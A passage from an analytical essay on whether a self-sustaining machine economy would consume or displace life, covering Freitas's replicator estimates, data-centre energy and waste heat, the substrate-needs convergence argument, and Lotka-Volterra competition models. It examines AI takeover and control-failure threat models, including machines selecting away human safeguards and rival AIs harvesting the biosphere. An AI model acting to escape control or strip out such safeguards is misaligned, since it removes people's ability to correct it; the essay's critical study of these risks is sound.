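This also lowers the heat estimate. Burning the other three quarters would release about 1.4 × 10²² joules. Over 20 months, that is about half a watt per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with about 20 watts in Freitas's calculation. A lack of energy would therefore limit a slow conversion more than heat would. A conversion in three hours would still be impossible, because it would release heat seven times as fast as sunlight arrives and burn or boil most of the living matter the robots need.

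Living matter would also grow back. Freitas estimates that the robots would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of it each year to outpace this regrowth.

His paper also describes airborne robots that could kill life without eating it, building themselves from gases in the air and running on sunlight. In his model, one such robot could multiply in about two days into a cloud that blocked sunlight over the whole Earth. The cloud would weigh about 370 million tonnes, roughly 1/1,500 of the weight of the carbon in living things. Even microscopic robots, then, could destroy the biosphere much faster by blocking sunlight than by consuming living matter.

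Freitas concludes that vigilant authorities could detect all these attacks early and respond with defensive robots. This is somewhat reassuring if people or friendly machines are still in charge, but not if the machines that control the planet are releasing the attacking robots.

### Robots that run on flies and data centres that run on coal

Engineers have built robots that eat, though on a very small scale. EcoBot-II, from the University of the West of England, ran on dead flies, which bacteria from sewage sludge digested in microbial fuel cells. The cells turned some of the energy released into electricity. Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues reported in *Energetically autonomous robots* (2006) that the robot ran for 12 days in endurance tests. It could move towards light, measure the temperature and send its readings by radio.

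The robot weighed one kilogram and moved 30 centimetres an hour, according to Shepard (2004), in *English University Creates Microbial Fuel Cell Robot*. Even lifting a kilogram straight up at that speed takes less than a thousandth of a watt. A solar cell five millimetres square would produce about that much on average outdoors. According to the project's web page, University of the West of England's *Robots and autonomy*, the robot would act in bursts because the fuel cells were not meant to power continuous movement.

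Its successor, EcoBot-III (2010), collected its own food and water and got rid of its waste. According to Scientific American, this kept the bacteria from being poisoned by their own waste. Its makers provided the food it collected, which was partly processed sewage.

Burning plants gives much more power. In the 2000s, the US defence research agency DARPA funded the Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR), a planned military robot that would gather vegetation and burn it to run a steam engine. Its designers estimated that 68 kilograms of plants would take it about 160 kilometres. After news reports claimed that it would eat corpses, the companies involved said that it would be strictly vegetarian. The project is not known to have produced a working robot that foraged for its own fuel.

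Data centres consume organic matter on a far larger scale, almost all of it fossil. They used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. Coal supplied about 30% of data centres' electricity and renewables about 27%, according to the IEA's *Energy supply for AI* (2025). Natural gas supplied 26% and nuclear power 15%, according to IEA figures in Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. Coal and gas together therefore supplied more than half.

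Developers in the United States are building gas-fired plants at data centres because grid connections are slow. The IEA thinks such plants could provide 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. When machines are short of power today, their owners turn to gas, which formed from buried organic matter, is plentiful, and holds more energy per tonne than wood.

If power stations burned all living matter, they could run data centres at their 2025 level of electricity use for nearly 4,000 years. The same fuel would last only about 41 years if demand kept growing by 17% a year.

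### Waste heat

Growth would also release more heat, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Machines that released 1% as much heat would use 1,200 terawatts, about 60 times as much energy as humans use now.

The radiation formula gives a first estimate of the warming. Because the heat radiated depends on T⁴, 1% more heat raises the temperature by about a quarter of 1%, or 0.7°C. The real effect would be larger, since warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and water. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the Earth by about 3°C. Spread over the Earth's surface, 1,200 terawatts is 2.4 watts per square metre. In proportion, that gives

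2.4 / 3.9 × 3°C ≈ 1.8°C

This would come on top of any warming from greenhouse gases, and the oceans would delay much of it for decades.

An economy using 1,200 terawatts could not run for long on organic fuel. Living matter would last six months and recoverable fossil fuel about a year. The power would have to come from nuclear reactors or the Sun. Solar panels on the ground add little heat, because the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but panels that delivered 1,200 terawatts of electricity would cover about 22% of the Earth's land. Machines that collected and used sunlight in space would avoid both the heat and the land use, as long as they didn't block the Earth's own light.

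### How soon the heat could matter

Going from 20 to 1,200 terawatts takes just under six doublings. Data centres used an average of 55 gigawatts in 2025, so they would need about 14 doublings to reach 1,200 terawatts. The time needed depends mainly on how long each doubling takes.

| Doubling time | Starting from all human energy use | Starting from data centres |
|---|---|---|
| 35 years (growth of 2% a year) | 207 years | 504 years |
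| 5 years (IEA projection for data centres to 2030) | 30 years | 72 years |
| 1.7 years (AI-focused data centres in 2025) | 10 years | 25 years |
| 1 year (fully automated economy) | 6 years | 14 years |

The one-year figure is based on *The industrial explosion* and Binder's similar estimate. It assumes that energy use grows as fast as the economy. Growth will be slower until machines can do all the necessary work.

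The IEA expects much less, estimating that economic growth due to AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, because most of the growth would be in services that use little energy. It also reports that shortages of gas turbines and memory chips are already holding back data centres. The IEA models AI that makes an economy of human workers more productive, so its estimate would not apply to a self-sufficient machine economy.

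Making AI more efficient does not necessarily reduce its total energy use. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, yet data centres use more electricity because people run more tasks, including much more demanding ones.

If machine heat doubled every year, warming would lag far behind it, and the oceans would hardly have responded when machine heat reached 1% of absorbed sunlight. Less than seven years later, if growth continued, the machines would release as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. By the radiation formula alone, that would eventually raise the average temperature by more than 50°C. Machines that cared only about their own cooling would have some reason to stop earlier or move their work into space, but they might tolerate much more heat than a forest can.

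### From burning forests to blocking the Sun

Living matter becomes less valuable as fuel as a machine economy uses more energy. All living matter could supply an economy at today's level of energy use for 30 years, one using 1,200 terawatts for six months, and one using the Sun's entire output for 50 microseconds. A machine economy would therefore gain most from burning forests at the start, when it had few other sources of energy, though coal and gas would still be available then.

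The most plausible case for machines burning living matter on a large scale is a race between rival AI systems, which could make even a small gain worth taking. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano calls the time saved by harvesting the biosphere's energy "a rounding error" compared with the time machines would lose by keeping the Earth livable. But he also suggests that AI systems at war might grab whatever was nearby, since a lead of a few days could give one of them a much larger share of everything that followed.

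In peacetime, an expanding economy would do more damage by taking land and changing the climate. Schramski and colleagues estimate that living things held roughly 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon about 2,000 years ago, and that people have since reduced that by about 45%, mainly through changes in land use such as clearing forests. Some of the trees became fuel or timber, but farmers often wanted the ground more than the wood. Machines that needed sites for mines, factories and solar panels would have the same reason to clear a forest, even if they had no use for anything in it.

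Once machines were collecting most of the Sun's output, Earth's heat and land would matter less to them, and the main threat to life would be the loss of sunlight. They might still burn the forests, but most of the trees would already be dying if the machines had cut off the light.

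## The argument from what hardware needs

Substrate-needs convergence is the argument that machines would gradually remake the planet to suit their own hardware, and that life would die out as a result. The argument is meant to hold even for machines that value forests and so have no reason to burn them or cut off their light. It comes from Forrest Landry's dialogue *No People as Pets*. Remmelt Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem*, developed it into the claim that no control method can safely contain machinery that learns and sustains itself. Will Petillo concludes that the only way to be safe from such machinery is not to build it.

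Most of the argument is about displacement. The prediction that machines would also consume all carbon-based life comes from the lay summary, *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, on which Landry gave notes and feedback.

### How worn-out parts could change a planet

The argument has five steps:

1. Hardware wears out, so a self-sufficient machine economy has to replace its own parts. It runs the mines, chemical plants and chip factories that this requires.
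2. Parts and programs vary, and each affects its surroundings in many small ways. If an effect helps a certain kind of part to last longer or get built more often, that kind becomes more common.
3. Hardware needs heat, cold, dryness and chemicals that living things cannot bear.
4. No built-in safeguard can track every effect of every part, so the machines cannot stop this selection.
5. The environment therefore drifts towards what suits hardware and out of the range in which organisms can live.

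Suppose one design of chip factory releases a gas that poisons plants but doesn't harm machines, and another spends 2% of its output on capturing the gas. If each generation of factories builds the next in proportion to its output, the dirtier design gains about 2% on the cleaner one per generation, even if no machine wants to poison anything. After 100 generations, the ratio of dirtier to cleaner factories has grown more than sevenfold.

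Omohundro's chess robot takes over computers because they help its plan. In *The Control Problem*, Ellen stresses that substrate-needs convergence involves no plan, only physical effects that the machines mostly don't track. He compares it to the evolution of feathers. Small dinosaurs weren't trying to fly when they evolved hair-like growths on their front legs, but the growths later proved useful for gliding and then for flight.

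Ellen also cites *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite that reproduces in cats. Infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats, so cats catch them more easily. A rat is far more capable than the parasite but cannot stop it. Similarly, a small piece of code might redirect a much more intelligent machine. Ellen notes that the comparison is flawed in one way, because the altered code need not harm the machine. It might help the machine to grow. The safeguards people had built in would then hold the machine back, and selection would tend to remove them.

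### Machines that start out friendly

The indifference argument assumes a machine that places no value on life. Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, instead assumes a superintelligence that starts out following human goals, and asks whether selection would still push it towards making the world unsafe. He starts there because he thinks a superintelligence without such goals would probably kill everyone anyway, for reasons that don't depend on selection.

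One reader objected that a machine that cared about people would notice the danger too and shut itself down. The reader compared it to a villager who has been bitten by a werewolf, learns that he will kill everyone he loves at the next full moon, and stops himself while he still can.

Petillo answered that this depends on when the machine finds out. If it is still inside a laboratory, it might only have to persuade its operators that building such machines is a bad idea. If it already runs much of the world, shutting down could make things worse, because the parts hardest to switch off would keep running.

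Another commenter replied that the machine might stop caring about people once it worked out that it couldn't protect them forever. This doesn't follow, since doctors know that every patient will eventually die and still treat them. A machine that valued people would have a reason to delay the harm as long as it could, and a delay of a million years would be worth a great deal.

### Heat, cold and water

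According to the summary of Landry's work, carbon reactions generally occur between −100 and 500°C and silica reactions between 500 and 3,000°C. These ranges fit some familiar cases but have many exceptions. Concrete hardens through reactions between silicates and water at ordinary temperatures, and diatoms build their silica shells in cold seawater. In a blast furnace, carbon removes the oxygen from iron ore at well over 1,000°C.

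Making chips requires extreme conditions, including melting silicon at 1,414°C and using toxic gases and strong acids. Factories confine these conditions to sealed equipment and keep the surrounding rooms at about 21°C, because even a small change in temperature can spoil the alignment of a chip's layers. Finished chips don't need extreme cold, and many data centres take in air at 18 to 27°C, a range most people would find comfortable.

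The claim that machines would want a world without water and oxygen is also doubtful, because chipmaking uses both. A large chip factory uses millions of litres of water a day, and manufacturers heat silicon in oxygen or steam to grow a thin insulating layer on it. According to the summary, artificial life would want to prevent rust. Steel does rust, but painting it is easier than removing 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen from the air.

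Ellen writes that hardware can withstand, and needs, a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people do. But hardware can withstand a condition without needing it. If a factory works equally well whether it is 10°C or 60°C outside, selection among factories will not push the outside temperature in either direction. It will favour good insulation, since heat that leaks out of a furnace is wasted energy.

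The premise is stronger for waste. Releasing a poison is often cheaper than containing it, as in the example of the two factories. Solvents from early chip factories contaminated groundwater in Silicon Valley, even though the people who ran the factories lived nearby and needed safe drinking water. Machines would have less reason to prevent such contamination because they don't drink water.

Ellen regards temperature as a misleading example because people can measure and control it. He is concerned about the countless subtler conditions that machines would need and that nobody could control. This claim is hard to test without a list of those conditions. It has some force, because organisms depend on a narrow set of conditions, and an undirected change to their surroundings is more likely to hurt them than to help. But this is a reason to expect pollution from any large industry run without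 regard for life, and it doesn't show that selection among machine parts would steer the whole planet in one direction.

### Exact copies

Natural selection needs variation. Frozen Evolution's *Natural selection requires that systems contain elements exhibiting variability* contrasts organisms with crystals, whose atoms or molecules determine their shape. If machines copied their designs exactly, selection could sort the existing designs but would then have no new variation to act on.

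Digital copying can come very close to this. Suppose a machine stores three copies of its design and corrects any disagreement by majority vote. If each copy of a given bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks, the chance that at least two of the three flip is

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

or three in a trillion. With five copies, at least three would have to flip, and the chance falls to about one in 10¹⁷. Each extra pair of copies makes an uncorrected error far rarer, provided that the errors are independent.

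Ellen has heard this objection often, especially from researchers trained in mathematics or physics. In the comments on *The Control Problem*, he says they overlook what error correction involves in practice. A reply under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* accepts that error correction works well for individual bits, and that backups work well in aircraft, whose software isn't constantly changing. But a machine that learns changes its own code on purpose, and majority voting can preserve the new code perfectly without showing whether the change was safe.

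This is a good reply, and it means that exact copying alone would not stop selection. Machines could still limit which changes get passed on. A factory could learn to schedule its deliveries better without being able to alter the design of the next factory. Such limits would slow improvement, so they would be hard to maintain among competing machine economies and easier to maintain in one with no rivals.

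Even a single machine economy would have many semi-independent parts, and some might start multiplying at the expense of the rest, as cancer cells do. In animals, most cells keep their growth in check, and the immune system destroys many of those that don't. If these defences fail, the animal dies, but the cancer very rarely spreads to others. If one machine economy covered the planet, there would be no other economy to survive a similar failure.

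Ellen adds that immune systems evolved because they help the animals that have them. A safeguard that protected only humans would slow the machines down without benefiting them, so selection would work against it. This is true of safeguards against parts that harm life while helping the machine economy. The machines would have their own reasons to destroy parts that harmed the economy by multiplying, but they would stop the useful polluters only if they valued living things.

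### How much control is enough

Petillo's version depends on the claim that a superintelligence, to keep its parts working towards its original goals, would need an amount of control "strictly greater than the maximum degree of control available to any system". He writes that proving this is beyond the scope of his post. Several readers identified this claim as the main point of disagreement, and Petillo agrees that the conclusion fails if it is false.

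Ellen argues that to control something, a machine has to detect a problem, work out what to do and then act. Its sensors take in only part of what is happening, its models leave things out, and its actions are imprecise. Selection needs no sensors or models, because it works on whatever effects the parts have. Ellen also argues that a more complex machine controls an even smaller share of its effects, so greater intelligence would not overcome these limits.

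No machine could track everything it does, but it might not need to. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C by measuring only the temperature and correcting it when it drifts, without tracking any of the roughly 10²⁷ molecules in the air. To keep forests alive, machines would have to hold certain conditions within limits, and most of their other effects wouldn't matter. Nobody has measured how much control this would take or how much a superintelligence would have, so any comparison of the two remains an assertion.

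In a related objection, a commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argued that small errors don't have to build up until a system fails, because engineers can add backups and leave wide safety margins. The commenter added that people run many dangerous systems with very low failure rates, and that a more intelligent machine should do better.

The reply used the example of Boeing to argue that control fails where nobody thought to look, and that people can add more checks without knowing whether they are checking the right things. After two crashes of its 737 Max, the company and its regulator had strong reason to be careful, but in 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening came off another Max in flight because workers had not put the bolts back.

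The example shows that a careful organisation can still make serious mistakes, but not that mistakes accumulate without limit. The aircraft landed, nobody died, and the regulator grounded similar planes until airlines had inspected them. Flying has become much safer over the decades even though individual failures still happen.

Machines could also discover what matters to organisms by watching them. If trees started dying, the machines could look for the cause, even if they had never suspected the chemical responsible. People did something similar with the ozone layer, which industrial gases were damaging without anyone intending it. In another discussion, Petillo himself lists the ozone hole as a real threat that countries averted by responding to early warnings. He would answer that people had to respond because their own lives depended on it, whereas machines could ignore the damage and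 survive. But then the outcome depends on whether the machines care about the organisms, and the argument is supposed to work even if they do.

The summary of Landry's work also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no single program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property. A perfect safety checker for all software is therefore impossible. But a cautious machine would not need one, because it could run only programs it could prove safe and reject the rest, including many harmless ones.

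The summary accepts that some programs can be checked but says that an AGI could not be restricted to those. It defines AGI as a machine with "self-agency", meaning no limits on its decisions. On that definition the claim is correct, because a machine restricted to checkable programs would not count as an AGI. In a comment on the summary, the AI safety researcher Linda Linsefors called the definition odd, since there is no strong reason people have to build such a machine.

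### The barrier

Landry starts the second part of the case by supposing that machines and living things could share the Earth if a barrier kept their environments apart. According to the summary, organisms could not maintain the barrier, because machines would be stronger and have more energy. The machines would therefore have to maintain it, and it would have to be perfect forever. A gap could let toxins in or let air and water out. If even one self-expanding machine got through a "pinhole", it would multiply and consume everything on the other side.

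A machine that breached the barrier would need mines, power and factories before it could multiply, so the breach would not necessarily spread like this. If the machine brought 1,000 tonnes of equipment and doubled its mass every year, the rate projected for a fully automated economy, it would take about 29 years to match the 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living things. The machines maintaining the barrier would have a much larger industry from the start and could destroy the intruder long before then. Microscopic replicators like those Freitas describes could spread much faster, though he thinks vigilant defenders could stop them too.

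If breaches can be repaired, the barrier doesn't have to be perfect. If there are 100 breaches a year and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of getting out of control, one would do so about once in ten million years. This assumes that the chance stays constant, but if the same machine designed every safeguard, one hidden fault could disable them all at once.

The summary argues, however, that machines would have no reason to maintain a barrier. It divides everything people can trade into physical labour, intelligence and reproduction. Machines would be stronger, more efficient and better at thinking than people, and would have no use for human reproduction. It concludes that people could never offer them anything of value.

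Economists have a standard objection, known as comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can make 1,000 parts or inspect 100 in an hour, while a person can make one or inspect one. The machine gives up making 10 parts for each inspection it does, while the person gives up making only one. If the machine gives the person five parts for each inspection, both gain, even though the machine is better at both jobs.

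A machine could therefore be better at everything and still trade with people, but that trade might not keep anyone alive. If an hour's food costs more than five parts, the person starves, and the machine might do better by using the farmland for something else. The summary's list also leaves out income from property. A retired landlord can live on rent, but only while the tenants, or someone else, respect the landlord's ownership.

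The larger problem is that machines could have a reason to protect life even if it had nothing to trade with them. People look after pets, ancient trees and injured birds that have nothing to trade. Linsefors objected that this part of the argument only restates the familiar alignment problem of how to make machines care about people when they have no practical need to. She thought Landry might be pointing to an additional risk but was not convinced that it was unsolvable.

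A reply, apparently by Landry, argued that values depend on metabolism, meaning how a being gets and uses energy. It claimed that the goals of two beings become more compatible over time if their metabolisms are similar, and less compatible if they differ. Since machines use different energy and a wider range of elements than we do, it concluded that their goals must eventually diverge from ours.

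There is good evidence against this rule. Bees and flowers get their energy in different ways, and they cooperate because each provides something the other lacks. Beings with similar metabolisms often compete the hardest, because they want the same things. The summary itself says that humans outcompeted chimpanzees for resources, and few animals have a metabolism closer to ours.

The barrier argument therefore adds little to the indifference argument. The summary's final answer to whether machines could keep people alive by monitoring a limited number of conditions, such as temperature, is that they would have no reason to, which is a claim about what machines would want. The argument from selection is the only part that could still apply to machines that wanted to protect life.

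The claim that machines would consume living things has even less support. Most of the atoms a machine could use are in rock, air and water, and having no predators doesn't give it a reason to prey on living things.

### Landry's 500 years

Landry estimates that selection among the parts of self-sufficient machines would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. This seems very fast compared with the 3.7 billion years that life has existed. Ellen gives four reasons for the difference:

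- Machines would start with working code and factories, whereas life started from nothing.
- Standard hardware lets the same code run anywhere, so a change can spread without much matter having to move.
- Machines could make new parts in days to months, while humans take decades to grow up.
- The Earth is much further from the conditions that machines need than from those that organisms need, so machines would change it more.

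The first three are reasons to expect selection among machines to be faster than biological evolution, but none of them implies a figure of 500 years. The fourth depends on the claim that hardware needs a very different planet, and conditions inside data centres do not support that claim.

A simple calculation shows how uncertain the figure is. Suppose one part in a billion is of a kind that harms life, and this kind has a small advantage each time parts are replaced. The table shows how long that kind would take to make up half of all parts.

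| Advantage at each replacement | Parts replaced monthly | Parts replaced every five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 years | 1,100 years |
| 1% | 170 years | 10,000 years |
| 0.1% | 1,700 years | 100,000 years |

Landry's estimate falls within this range, but so do estimates 25 times shorter and 200 times longer. The harmful parts would then need more time to change the planet. But if machines' energy use kept doubling every year, their waste heat would threaten life within a few decades, so ordinary growth could do the damage long before this kind of selection did.

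One reader of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* suspected that the argument works only if there is unlimited time for everything possible to happen. On any timescale that matters, the reader said, only an incompetent superintelligence would let its own parts defeat its goals. Petillo replied that the argument does not assume infinite time, and that the machine would fail however well it used its resources, because the task is impossible. The dispute still depends on whether the machine would need more control than it has, which has not been proven.

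### Sacred cows

Mitchell Porter, who debated Ellen in the comments on *The Control Problem*, accepts that hardware's needs would put some pressure on machines. He compares this to how oxygen-using life is thought to have replaced much of what lived before it. But he doubts that this pressure must overcome every other influence, and points out that machines would have the rest of the solar system to use. Ellen replies that some machines would stay on Earth, just as an invasive species in Australia would never leave all at once for another island.

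Porter then asked why parents can teach a child to use the toilet but nobody could teach a machine civilisation to stay off the Earth. Ellen replied that children depend on adults and have evolved to learn from them. Children also stop growing, and one who refuses to learn does little harm. Machines would not depend on us and could keep expanding, and even a few that disobeyed could end civilisation.

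Porter's other example was India's sacred cows. Hindus could eat them, but most have refused to for a very long time, which suggests that a culture can resist an obvious material incentive. Ellen replied that cows need much the same environment as people, that they provide milk, and that some Indians do slaughter or export them. He also said that Hinduism, at about 4,000 years old, is too young to be a test of evolution, which works on humans over millions of years.

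The point about milk is a good one because it means restraint requires less sacrifice than it seems. Another commenter gave an economic explanation, that a family without enough land can let its cow graze on other people's. The point about time fits badly with Landry's estimate. At 25 years per generation, 4,000 years is 160 human generations. If machine parts last three years, 500 years is about 167 generations of parts. Machines might change more in each generation, but 160 generations can't be far too few for humans and plenty for machines.

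Ellen also says that restraint would have to be almost universal, since a small number of expanding machines could kill everyone. This assumes that the other machines would let them. Societies don't rely on every citizen being honest, because they have police. If most machines protected the Earth and were stronger than those that didn't, individual failures need not be fatal. Porter makes a similar point about engineering, where a system can have many safeguards that would all have to fail together. Ellen replies that such safeguards work for stable systems, but that machines that keep learning would eventually behave in ways their safeguards were not designed for.

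Porter thinks whether an intelligent system can control its own evolution depends on the system and its world. He says it would be easy to describe simple imaginary worlds in which control succeeds, so anyone who claims control is impossible has to explain what prevents it in ours. Ellen instead asks critics to show that the forces of selection are simple enough for a machine to model.

Porter is right about the burden of proof. People who say only that machines might fail to control their evolution can point to the difficulty of the task, but Landry and Ellen say that success is impossible in principle, which needs more support. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, the reply was that formal reasoning would not help people who did not yet understand the argument, and that understanding it had taken long conversations. That may be so, but readers have little reason to accept a conclusion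 whose proof they cannot check.

Ellen also has a more modest fallback position. He says that if controlling such machines were merely impractical, that would still be enough reason to restrict companies' development of AI. This position is easier to defend because it requires only that the risk be large.

### Workers made of living tissue

Petillo asked whether the argument would apply if companies bioengineered living creatures that could do the work of advanced AI. Proponents answered that it would not, or only to a limited extent, because such creatures would need water, oxygen and mild temperatures. An economy that maintained them would therefore also have to maintain many of the conditions that other organisms need. The proponents added that the original problem would return if the creatures moved their minds onto networked machines.

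The concession makes clear that the argument is about hardware, not intelligence. Bioengineered workers might still be unsafe, since they could compete with wild organisms or eat them.

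## Whether competition must end in consumption or extinction

Competitors don't have to eat each other, and many coexist for a very long time. Oaks and beeches, for example, compete for light in the same woods. Machines might similarly take some of what life uses without consuming living things or wiping them out. Ecologists can work out when such coexistence is possible using equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra proposed independently in the 1920s. Both also proposed a separate pair of equations for predators and their prey.

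### Two populations on one planet

A population with a limited supply of resources grows until it reaches its carrying capacity, the largest amount its surroundings can support. The competition equations add a second population that uses some of the same supply. For life (L) and machines (M), they are

dL/dt = r₁L × (1 − (L + aM) / K₁)

dM/dt = r₂M × (1 − (M + bL) / K₂)

- L and M are the amounts of life and machinery, and dL/dt and dM/dt are how fast they change.
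- r₁ and r₂ are how fast life and machinery grow when resources are plentiful.
- K₁ and K₂ are their carrying capacities, the amount each would reach without the other.
- a is the overlap of machines on life. It compares how much a unit of machinery holds life back with how much another unit of life would.
- b is the overlap of life on machines, measured the same way.

LibreTexts' *Lotka-Volterra formulation* explains that with an overlap of one half, two units of the competitor harm a population as much as one more unit of the population itself. With an overlap of 0, the competitor has no effect because it uses a separate niche, or set of conditions and resources.

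Both populations persist if each can grow from a very small size while the other is at its carrying capacity. When life is rare and machinery is at K₂, the bracket in the first equation is close to 1 − aK₂/K₁. That is positive only if K₁ is greater than aK₂. By the same reasoning, machines can grow from rarity only if K₂ is greater than bK₁. *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) combines the two conditions:

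a < K₁/K₂ < 1/b

If only one population can grow when rare, it drives out the other. If neither can, one still disappears, and *Direct competition and mutualism* explains that the survivor depends partly on how much of each there was at the start.

Suppose that life and machines each have a carrying capacity of 100, the overlap of machines on life is 0.3, and the reverse overlap is 0.1. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the overlap between life and a machine economy. The formula for the point where both populations stop changing, given by Badali and Zilman (2020), in *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion*, yields

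L = (K₁ − aK₂) / (1 − ab) = (100 − 30) / 0.97 ≈ 72

M = (K₂ − bK₁) / (1 − ab) = (100 − 10) / 0.97 ≈ 93

Both persist, though life loses more than a quarter of what it would otherwise have. Suppose better technology lets the same planet support more machinery while the overlaps stay the same.

| Machines' carrying capacity on Earth | Life | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72 | 93 |
| 200 | 41 | 196 |
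| 300 | 10 | 299 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Life disappears once the machines' capacity passes 333, which is 100 divided by 0.3. The growth rates affect only how long this takes. If life could grow by 5% a year in good conditions, 1,000 units of machinery would make it shrink by at least about 10% a year, so it would halve within seven years.

An overlap of only 0.3 can be fatal when carrying capacities differ. LibreTexts warns that the common rule, that competitors coexist if each holds itself back more than it holds back the other, is misleading in this case. If machinery has a carrying capacity of 1,000 and life has one of 100, one more unit of machinery slows the growth of machinery by a thousandth of its maximum rate and the growth of life by 0.3/100, or three thousandths, of its maximum rate. Machines therefore hold life back three times as much as they hold themselves back.

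The outcome changes if most of the machines' capacity is away from Earth. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 units are in space, where machinery takes nothing that life needs. The Earth's capacity for machines is then still 100, so life settles at 72 and the machines on Earth at 93. Counting the machines in space, there is about 14 times as much machinery as life, but life on Earth is no worse off than in the original example. Life would still die out if the machines in space sent back enough energy or material to raise the Earth's capacity for machinery above 333.

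### What the equations leave out

The equations treat all life as one population, but some organisms would suffer far more than others. Microbes deep underground need almost nothing that a solar farm uses, while a forest needs the same land and light. A total of 72 could therefore mean that every species lost about a quarter of its numbers, or that forests disappeared and microbes thrived.

The simple equations also treat capacities and overlaps as fixed, though engineers can change both. More efficient machines might need less land for each unit of work, but their owners might then build more of them. The equations leave out chance as well. Badali and Zilman found that random births and deaths eventually eliminate one competitor even where the equations predict coexistence. The average time this takes grows exponentially with population size unless the two niches overlap completely. Chance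 would therefore be a serious danger to a few hundred people in a reserve but would pose little danger to a large population.

Most importantly, the model assumes that both populations grow as far as their resources allow, and it leaves out decisions. People or machines could choose to hold the machinery on Earth at 50 units, and life would then recover to 85 no matter how much more machinery the planet could support. They could also choose to kill all life.

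### Why a predator can be less dangerous than a competitor

For prey (N) and predators (P), the standard equations are

dN/dt = gN − cNP

dP/dt = ecNP − mP

Here g is the growth rate of the prey without predators, c is the share of the prey that each predator catches per unit of time, e is the amount of new predator that each unit of prey supports, and m is the predators' death rate. Predators decline whenever N falls below m/(ec). If each predator catches 1% of the prey a year, ten prey support one new predator, and 20% of predators die each year, then the predators decline when there are fewer than 200 prey, and the remaining prey can then recover.

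The competition equations contain no such check. If life disappeared in the original example, machinery would rise from 93 to 100 because it could use the resources life had been using. Unlike a specialist predator, which suffers when its prey runs out, a competitor that does not need the other population gains from its disappearance. Machines that never consume living matter could therefore be more dangerous to life than machines that depend on it entirely.

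The check on predators can also fail. In the 1930s the biologist Georgy Gause put single-celled predators called *Didinium* in a tube with *Paramecium*, their prey. The predators ate all the prey and then starved. Some prey survived only when he added sediment where they could hide.

Predators can also eliminate a prey species more easily when they have something else to eat. According to *Effects and biological consequences of the predator-mediated apparent competition II*, a predator with only one kind of prey starves before it can find the last of them, but a second kind can keep it alive while it eliminates the first. *The Functional Response of a Generalist Predator* notes that predators with varied diets are not closely tied to any one prey and can drive rare species extinct.

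Most machines that burned living matter could also use sunlight, coal or uranium, so a shortage of trees would not stop them. A machine that could run only on wood would have to leave some trees standing or plant more, much as people who depend on sheep breed them.

### Extinctions caused by introduced species

Among species that people have moved to new places, predators have done far more damage than competitors. The New York Times (2008) reported on an analysis by the ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines of every documented vertebrate extinction linked to an invasive species. Introduced predators such as foxes, cats and rats caused four-fifths of these extinctions, and there was little evidence that competition caused any.

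*Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* links invasive species to the loss of 82 species and 70 subspecies of birds. Predation played a part in 117 cases, habitat degradation in 31, disease in 29 and competition in only 6, with some birds counted in more than one group. Davis (2003), in *Biotic Globalization*, also concludes that competition from introduced species is unlikely to be a common cause of extinction, compared with habitat loss or interactions such as predation.

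This is the best evidence that competitors can live together, but it has weaknesses even for ordinary species. *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions* argues that comparing animals with plants is misleading, because an introduced predator kills quickly while a plant that loses to a competitor may take a very long time to die out. Its seeds can also survive in the soil after the last adult has died. Some extinctions caused by competition may therefore have begun but not finished.

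The evidence also may not apply to machines. Sax explained the difference by saying, "If you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives." A competitor usually wins only in places that suit it. A grass that does well in wet soil may do badly in dry soil, so its rivals survive there. Catford, Bode and Tilman (2018), in *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions*, studied a different tradeoff, between competing well for a site and reaching new ones. Weak competitors can survive by getting to empty sites first. But people now introduce species repeatedly and in large numbers, often without their natural enemies. An invader with these advantages may escape the usual tradeoff and could displace native species completely.

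Machines could avoid many more of these compromises. The same design of solar panel works in a desert, a meadow or a cleared rainforest, and an owner can ship it to any of them. A machine economy that covered a region with panels and factories would also destroy habitat, which Davis lists among the more serious causes of extinction. The record of introduced species shows that organisms with similar limits can usually survive competition alone, but it is much weaker evidence that they would survive competitors that can rebuild the landscape.

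### The rise of oxygen

The closest known case of one form of life making the planet unfit for others began about 2.4 billion years ago. Cyanobacteria, microbes that use sunlight to split water, released oxygen as waste. Most life at the time had evolved without oxygen, which damages cells that have no defence against it. Biologists often call the result the oxygen catastrophe. Microbes leave few fossils, so nobody knows how many kinds died out.

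The cyanobacteria poisoned other organisms with their waste but did not eat them, and gained nothing from poisoning them except perhaps some space. A machine economy might displace living things in the same way, with heat or toxic chemicals.

But anaerobes, which live without oxygen, still flourish in mud, deep underground and in the guts of animals. Other microbes keep the mud habitable for them by using up oxygen before it gets far in. Oxygen also let cells get about 15 times as much energy from sugar, and large animals could not exist without it.

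Refuges would probably save some life from a machine economy too, but mostly microbes, since humans and forests could not live in mud. Life also had time to adapt to oxygen, which took roughly two billion years to approach its present level, but waste heat from a fast-growing machine economy could reach dangerous levels within decades.

### What people have done to other mammals

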